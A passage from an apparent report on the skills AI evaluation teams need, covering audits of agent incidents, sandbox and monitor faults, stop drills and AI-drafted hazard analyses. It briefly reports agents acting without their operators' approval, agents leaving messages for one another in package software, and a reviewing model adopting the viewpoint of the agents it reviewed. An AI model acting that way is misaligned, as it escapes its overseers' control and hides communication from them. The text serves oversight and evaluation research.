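Testing a model alone can mislead outside medicine too. *ChatBench* (2025) found that conclusions about the models changed significantly when people used the models to answer the same questions.

Rauh and colleagues link the shortage of studies with people to AI practitioners' preference for the automated benchmarks they know well, and recommend borrowing established methods from fields such as human-computer interaction. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) makes a similar case, citing Leveson's work on system safety. These papers offer some of the best support for the idea that missing expertise explains the failures, but there are also simpler explanations. At the National Academies workshop, Hanna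 Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University pointed to cost. A benchmark can run overnight, while a study with people needs volunteers, payments and often weeks of work.

Evaluators also skip steps from their own field. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing venues, which found that only 16% included any statistical testing. Machine learning researchers usually learn statistics, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason. If they skip statistical tests when nobody requires them, a course in hazard analysis may not be enough to make them do that either.

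### An audit of 22 agent incidents

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, looked for incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an AI agent did something its operator had not approved, or tried to. An incident counted only if there was a first-hand source, such as a report by the developer or a government institute. Bouke found 22, and checked whether the agent could have completed its task without breaking the rules:

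| Setting | Incidents | Impossible task | Possible task | Unknown | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 12 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Other internal test | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training or similar | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary use | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Twelve of the 22 incidents happened in evaluations, and at least five of those 12 involved an impossible task. In 19 of the 22, an environment meant to be isolated had a route to the internet. Because the same two faults turned up at several organisations, the cause is probably that the field has no habit of checking for them, rather than individual carelessness.

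These counts are limited evidence. Several incidents came from Irregular's tests, so they are not independent. The audit doesn't show how often tasks are impossible in tests that go well. A second person who judged whether each task was possible agreed with the first on only 55% of the incidents, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". Bouke also didn't examine who designed the tests or what training they had.

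Bouke separately audited 102 safety evaluations of agents. Only 26 fully counted stopping safely as a separate result, and 58 didn't record it at all. For whatever reason, many AI evaluators evidently don't measure whether an agent stops when it should.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could ask evaluators to prepare and run a mock hacking test containing several planted faults, such as an open internet connection, a task with no solution and an alarm that goes to an inbox nobody reads. They would randomly vary three things:

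- **Training:** half the evaluators take a short course in hazard analysis, and the rest take an equally long course on something else.
- **Time:** half have two days to prepare, and the rest have two weeks.
- **Authority:** half can stop the test themselves, and the rest need approval from a manager who wants the results quickly.

For each fault, the researchers would record whether the evaluator noticed it, whether she reported it and whether the test went ahead. If evaluators mainly lack training, those who took the course should notice more faults. If they mainly lack time, those given two weeks should notice more. If they mainly lack authority, evaluators who can stop the test should notice about as many faults as those who can't, but let fewer faulty tests go ahead.

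Suppose 40% of untrained evaluators notice a particular fault and 60% of trained ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 95 people in each half, or 190 in total. The same people could serve for all three comparisons. Testing whether training helps only people who have enough time would take many more participants. Participants might also look harder for faults than they would at work, because they know someone is studying them.

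An easier first step would be to ask the people involved in real incidents. Bouke proposes that incident reports should state whether the task was possible and whether the agent had a way to stop. Reports could also state what the test's designers had trained in, how much time they had, whether anyone had raised the hazard beforehand and who could have stopped the test. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR's researchers access to employees, so they could ask these questions about the Irregular incidents now.

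## The minimum competence an evaluation team needs

No study has shown how many of these failures training could have prevented, but AI companies have to choose evaluators now. Six have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under an agreement that doesn't define what qualifies an auditor.

Competence means the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a standard. A mechanical engineering degree is some evidence that a person understands cars, but a driving test is much better evidence that she can drive one. Rules for evaluators can require credentials or a demonstration of skill, and the newer rules for AI tend to emphasize degrees and years of experience.

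### What existing rules ask

The oldest relevant rules come from functional safety, which deals with control systems that people's lives depend on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Its main international standard is IEC 61508. UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving vehicles. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) is for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. The other rules come from the EU and from the British and American governments.

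| Rule | Whom it binds | Human factors | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Companies that adopt it, often because regulators treat it as good practice | Yes, within the hazard analysis | Required |
| UL 4600 | Developers that choose to follow it | Yes, including passengers and other road users | Required |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify AI management systems | Not in the knowledge auditors need | Not in the knowledge auditors need, which covers risk management |
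| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, and the bodies that check some of it | Mentions automation bias by name | Risk management, by any method |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Not a required specialism | Risk scenarios, by any method |
| UK roadmap (2025) | Nobody | Left open | Left open |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | No qualifications set | No qualifications set |

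IEC 61508 requires a company to ensure that everyone with safety responsibilities is competent for their duties. This competence includes knowledge of the technology, safety engineering and the law. The requirement gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse and the design gets more novel. By the same logic, a team testing a new kind of AI agent would need more expertise than one testing a familiar pump.

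Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance in 2007 on managing this competence. Under the guidance, an employer decides what each job requires, assesses people against those requirements and keeps checking them as the work changes. The guidance also covers contractors, which would be relevant to an AI developer that hires a firm like Irregular.

Under UL 4600, a developer writes a safety case and an independent assessor examines it. The standard lists many hazards to consider. It was published in 2020, two years after the Tempe crash. Even if it had existed then, it wouldn't have covered Uber's operator, because it deals with vehicles that have no human supervisor.

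ISO/IEC 42006 has the most specific requirements for audit staff. An auditor needs a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology (IT) or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training in this kind of audit, and previous audit experience. The team as a whole must also know about risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias. A human factors specialist with 20 years in aviation couldn't become an auditor without first working in IT or data protection, though an organisation could bring her in as a technical expert.

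These auditors examine a company's policies and procedures, not its models. But two of the standard's rules would improve almost any outside evaluation. Certifiers can't advise the companies they certify on AI, security or risk management. If a company withholds confidential information the auditors need, the audit can't go ahead until they get access. No such rule applied when researchers investigated OpenAI's agents in July.

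The EU's AI Act relies partly on notified bodies, organisations that a government authorises to check products before they go on sale. Under the Act, these bodies check only some high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices. Their staff must have experience and knowledge of the relevant kinds of AI, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements. These include human oversight, so the Act indirectly requires some knowledge of human factors.

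The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. A notified body that applied this research would ask for a trial in which the system gives some wrong answers and the provider counts how many the overseers catch.

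The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are studying. Evidence can include a PhD, recognised publications, having developed a widely used test, or three years of relevant work. Irregular's engineers would probably have qualified because they knew a lot about hacking. But they also needed to think about the harm their own test could do, and none of these qualifications is evidence of that ability.

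The UK government's 2025 roadmap covers third-party AI assurance, the business of checking other organisations' AI. It proposes that a group of experts and companies write a code of ethics and work out which skills the job needs.

The White House accord is the newest of these agreements. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026 and agreed on dates in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

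According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also does not define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. She wants auditors to include technical testers, who understand how models behave and are attacked, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group would necessarily know how long a person can stay attentive while monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

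### A minimum drawn from the cases

The cases suggest a rule that lists tasks instead of qualifications. A team would have to show that it can do each of these, though no one person would need to do them all:

| Task | Cases that show the need | Evidence that the team can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards of the test itself | Irregular, OpenAI | An earlier analysis that made someone change a test before it ran |
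| Write a threat model and attack adaptively | Published safeguards | A safeguard that the team broke after fixed attacks had failed |
| Design a study with real users | Uber, medical chatbots, ChatGPT | A finished study of people like the future users, with a comparison group |
| Calculate false alarms and rare failures | Epic, Irregular | Correct answers to realistic problems |
| Reopen old risk decisions | AISI | A dated log with at least one decision that the team changed or withdrew |
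| Connect near misses | OpenAI | A warning from one team that changed what another team did |
| Stop a run | Irregular, OpenAI, AISI | A timed drill that staff didn't expect |

*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, proposes a similar set of skills for companies that use AI, including hazard analysis, threat modelling, sandboxing, the design of human oversight, and change management for model updates. The overlap supports the list above only mildly, because both lists rest largely on judgement.

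A beginner can do the hazard analysis without knowing all of STPA. She should be able to list everyone the test could harm, including people unconnected to it, and name the safeguards that protect each of them from the model. She should also check whether the task can be solved, whether the model can quit, and who is monitoring the test overnight. These questions would have covered much of what went wrong in the hacking tests.

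An evaluator should be able to calculate how many false alarms a monitor will produce for each true one, which is no harder than the calculations hospitals need for sepsis alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, staff will get about 22 false alarms for each true one. An evaluator who can't work this out may choose a monitor that staff will soon ignore.

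The user study needs the most specialised skill. Most teams could bring in a human factors specialist to design it, as long as someone on the team knows when a user study is necessary. The DECIDE-AI guideline for medical trials is a useful list of what to record.

For the drill, a colleague could make a machine in the sandbox connect to a harmless outside server that the team owns, without telling the staff when, and measure how long the run takes to stop. If the person on watch has to call a manager, that time includes reaching the manager. Staff would dislike a drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, but it would be informative because an agent can keep working all weekend.

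### Testing people with planted faults

An assessor could test a candidate's hazard analysis by planting several faults in an evaluation plan, such as an unsolvable task or an alarm that nobody receives, and asking the candidate to find them. A short test would be unreliable, though, because luck can help a poor candidate or hurt a good one.

Suppose a competent evaluator finds 80% of such faults and an incompetent one finds 40%. If the faults are equally hard to find and each is a separate chance, the share of each group that passes is:

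| Test | Competent evaluators who pass | Incompetent evaluators who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 faults, must find 4 | 74% | 9% |
| 10 faults, must find 7 | 88% | 5% |
| 20 faults, must find 13 | 97% | 2% |

The ten-fault test looks like a reasonable compromise, but it still fails about one competent evaluator in eight. Allowing a second attempt with a different plan would let nearly all competent evaluators pass, but it would also raise the pass rate for incompetent ones to about 11%.

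Real faults vary in difficulty, and candidates would soon learn which ones assessors tend to plant, so assessors would have to keep writing new plans, preferably based on recent near misses. The test also can't show what someone does when a deadline is close and the fault is inconvenient, so assessors have to look at past work as well.

### How much a team needs for different tests

A student scoring a chatbot on history questions shouldn't have to meet all these requirements. IEC 61508 requires more independence from a safety assessor when the stakes are higher. An independent colleague can assess a system whose failure could cause only a minor injury, but the assessor must come from an independent organisation if a failure could kill very many people.

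For AI evaluations, the stakes depend on whom the test itself could harm and on what people will decide because of the result. The table assumes an ordinary test of each kind:

| Task | Text benchmark | Study with users | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A page on how people could misread the score | Add harm to participants, such as bad medical advice | A full analysis before anyone builds the sandbox |
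| Threat model | Only if the test measures a safeguard | Add participants who might misuse the system | Always, with the agent itself as a possible attacker |
| Users | State that the score doesn't show how people will do | Recruit people like the real users | Test whoever supervises the agent |
| Old decisions | Reopen when people use the score for a new purpose | Also when sessions get longer or participants more vulnerable | Before every new model, longer run or relaxed safeguard |
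| Stopping | The evaluator can cancel the job | A named person can end any session | An automatic cut-off, and staff on watch who can stop the run themselves |
| Review | A colleague | A research ethics committee | Someone outside the team who doesn't need the results |

Calculating how often rare failures happen also becomes more important towards the right of the table. One failure in 10,000 tries barely changes a benchmark average, but an agent's one failure in 10,000 may be breaking into a company.

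Some benchmarks need more care than their column indicates. A multiple-choice test on viruses can't hurt anyone while it runs, but a developer might use the score to decide whether a model needs safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The evaluators don't need a sandbox, but they do need a biology expert and a reviewer who will challenge their conclusion. By contrast, an agent that can only rename files on a spare laptop with no network connection doesn't need someone to monitor it overnight.

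Banks have faced a similar problem with the mathematical models they use to make loans and manage money. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance that calls for "effective challenge", in which informed people who didn't build a model question it. According to *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a small bank could scale down the controls but not drop them entirely. That seems right for evaluators too, since even the student with the history questions ought to spend ten minutes on how people might misuse the score.

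### Training, specialists, outside reviewers and checklists

A company can train its existing evaluators, hire specialists, pay outsiders to review its tests, write checklists or use AI. Most will need a mixture, because each leaves different gaps.

Training reaches the people who are present when something odd happens. At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle recommended practical group exercises, and David Bates of Harvard warned against lectures and presentations. A short course could cover the alarm arithmetic and the questions to ask about a sandbox. It would work less well for the harder parts of hazard analysis, since Google struggled to teach engineers to draw a useful control structure in two days.

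Specialists bring experience that a course can't provide. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written to advise the US Air Force, names four kinds of expertise for research teams that study how people and AI work together: computer science, human factors engineering, sociotechnical science and systems engineering. It notes a lack of formal programmes that make people proficient in more than one of these fields, so a company will usually need several people to cover them. It also found that AI developers did not commonly analyse the setting in which people would use their systems. A specialist who joins after the team has chosen its test may be too late to correct that omission.

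Outside reviewers are less likely to share the team's habits and more likely to ask why nobody watches the logs at night. But they depend on the company for access, and they can make the same mistakes; Irregular was an outside evaluator. A developer that hires one still needs someone on staff who can judge the work.

Checklists are the cheapest option and work well for known faults, such as an open internet connection. Anthropic's new practices for its testing partners are partly such a checklist. Experience in surgery suggests that how people use a checklist matters as much as what is on it. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a short surgical checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario later adopted such checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths. One possible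 reason is that staff can tick the boxes without doing the checks.

A checklist also can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, few people would have listed the possibility that agents may leave messages for one another in the software that downloads packages, but someone with a diagram of what each agent could reach might have found it.

### AI-drafted safety analyses

An evaluator who has never done a hazard analysis can now ask a language model to draft one in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reviews earlier tests of this. In one, 64% of a model's answers about hazards contained something useful. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote for an STPA. When four models did a hazard analysis for the process industries, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. These studies date from 2023 to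 2025, and today's models would probably do considerably better.

Siddique worries more about how the draft affects its reader. The reader tends to think in the draft's categories, check what is there instead of looking for what is missing, and doubt herself when she finds something the AI didn't. Her manager also gives her less time because the draft appeared so quickly. An evaluator who starts with an AI's list of software faults might never ask about the person on the night shift.

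To estimate the effect, Siddique supposes that a person working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI finds 65%. The person reviewing the AI's draft keeps only part of her ability to find what it missed:

0.8 (categories) × 0.3 (time left for searching) × 0.7 (self-doubt) × 0.6 (shorter schedule) = 0.10

She therefore finds about 0.10 × 85%, or 8.6%, of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they find:

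65% + 8.6% × 35% = 68%

This is worse than the 85% she would have found alone. If she instead makes her own list first and then asks the AI what she missed, the formula gives 90%.

All of these inputs are assumptions, as Siddique acknowledges, and the result depends heavily on them. The paper states that reviewing a draft does no harm once the AI can find 74% of hazards alone, but its own formula gives 84%. If current models are well above that, the advice changes. The second column below puts a stronger AI into the same formulas:

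| Way of working | AI alone finds 65% | AI alone finds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Person works alone | 85% | 85% |
| Person reviews the AI's draft | 68% | 95% |
| Person works first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% | 92% |
| AI only formats and cross-references | 84% | 84% |

With the stronger AI, reviewing its draft gives the best result. It is hard to know which column is closer to the truth, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check the AI against.

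The paper also recommends having people and an AI work separately and then combining their lists, which it calculates would find 88%. That figure assumes three people, while the paper's other figures assume one. With one person, the formula gives 84%, slightly less than the 85% the paper gives for a person working alone. This can't be right, since adding the AI's list can't remove anything from the person's. The formula deducts 12 percentage points for blind spots that the person and the AI share, but the 85% has no such deduction.

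So the calculations don't establish how much AI help is worth. Siddique cites better evidence for the underlying worry from a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. AI can do many more tasks now, but people still have to recognise the ones it can't do.

Making one's own list before asking the AI takes little effort and protects against the worst case, but it works only if managers don't cut the time for it. In Siddique's formula, the gain from asking the AI to find gaps disappears if a shorter schedule makes the person just 8% less effective in her own analysis.

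An auditor can't tell from the finished document whether people made their own list before consulting the AI, so she could ask for the dated list. Extra care makes sense when the AI is closely related to the model under test, since the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

### Whether there are enough qualified people

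Few people know both AI and system safety, so a strict rule requiring evaluators to know both could leave important tests undone. It could also silence useful critics. Someone who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards in her spare time is doing a public service, and nobody should need a qualification to report a fault.

The minimum therefore makes most sense for organisations that run risky tests or whose results decide whether a model is released. Even there, a company can share a specialist between teams. Suppose it runs 100 benchmarks, ten user studies and three agent tests every three months:

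| Kind of test | Number | Specialist's time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text benchmark | 100 | 0.1 days | 10 days |
| Study with users | 10 | 2 days | 20 days |
| Agent with tools | 3 | 10 days | 30 days |

That comes to 60 days, or about three months of work for one person. The numbers are invented, and a large developer would need several specialists, but not one for every evaluator.

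The shortage also depends on where a company recruits. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* estimates that a few dozen people do fundamental work on securing AI infrastructure, such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to the essay, many more people are needed to secure agents in everyday use, but meeting that need is mainly a matter of investment. Aviation, medicine and the chemical industry already employ many people who analyse hazards or study how operators behave. They would need some time to learn about language models, but a rule that requires four years in IT excludes them.

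At first, a small evaluation firm might have to postpone an agent test until it found a reviewer. After the break-ins of 2026, a delay of a few weeks seems acceptable for a test that could harm strangers. The delay would be harder to justify if the developer released the model on schedule without the test, so the same rule would have to delay the release as well.

### Credentials and skill

People can collect certificates without getting better at finding hazards. The essay cites a 2025 survey in which roughly half of people working on AI governance had legal, privacy, ethics or compliance jobs, and concludes that paperwork is spreading faster than technical skill. If the audit profession grew the same way, auditors could produce many tidy reports and still miss a hazard such as an open internet connection.

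The opposite mistake is to turn away skilled people who have no certificate. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, anyone who broke a safeguard showed the relevant skill, whatever they had studied. The planted faults and the timed drill would treat such people fairly. The EU's code of practice partly allows for this by accepting experience in place of a PhD.

Credentials still have some use. A company with 200 applicants can't watch each of them run a study, so a certificate that requires a practical exam would save work. Qualifications in human factors or safety engineering also show that someone has spent years on problems that an AI evaluator may meet only once. It would be sensible to accept credentials as part of the evidence and also look at the person's work.

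### Competence without authority

The hardest objection to answer is that a competent evaluator may have no power to stop a release. OpenAI, for example, went ahead with the April 2025 update despite its testers' unease.

At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than their teammates and had to compromise on methods they considered important. A human factors specialist who joins a team of machine learning researchers could easily face the same problem. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added that people keep quiet about safety because they fear seeming incompetent or negative.

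Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding workers for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. If an AI company gave bonuses to evaluation teams with clean records, it would probably hear about fewer near misses, including some it badly needed to know about.

Rules can give evaluators some authority. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A similar rule for evaluations could let the person monitoring a run stop it without permission. It could also require a manager to sign written reasons for restarting the run, although the manager could still make a bad decision.

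Stopping a run therefore belongs on the list of tasks, even though it takes little technical skill. A drill at OpenAI before the June 27 alert might have shown whether staff were willing to interrupt expensive research on incomplete evidence. The auditors that the six companies are hiring could ask when someone last stopped a test over a safety concern, how long the stop took and whether that person still runs tests.
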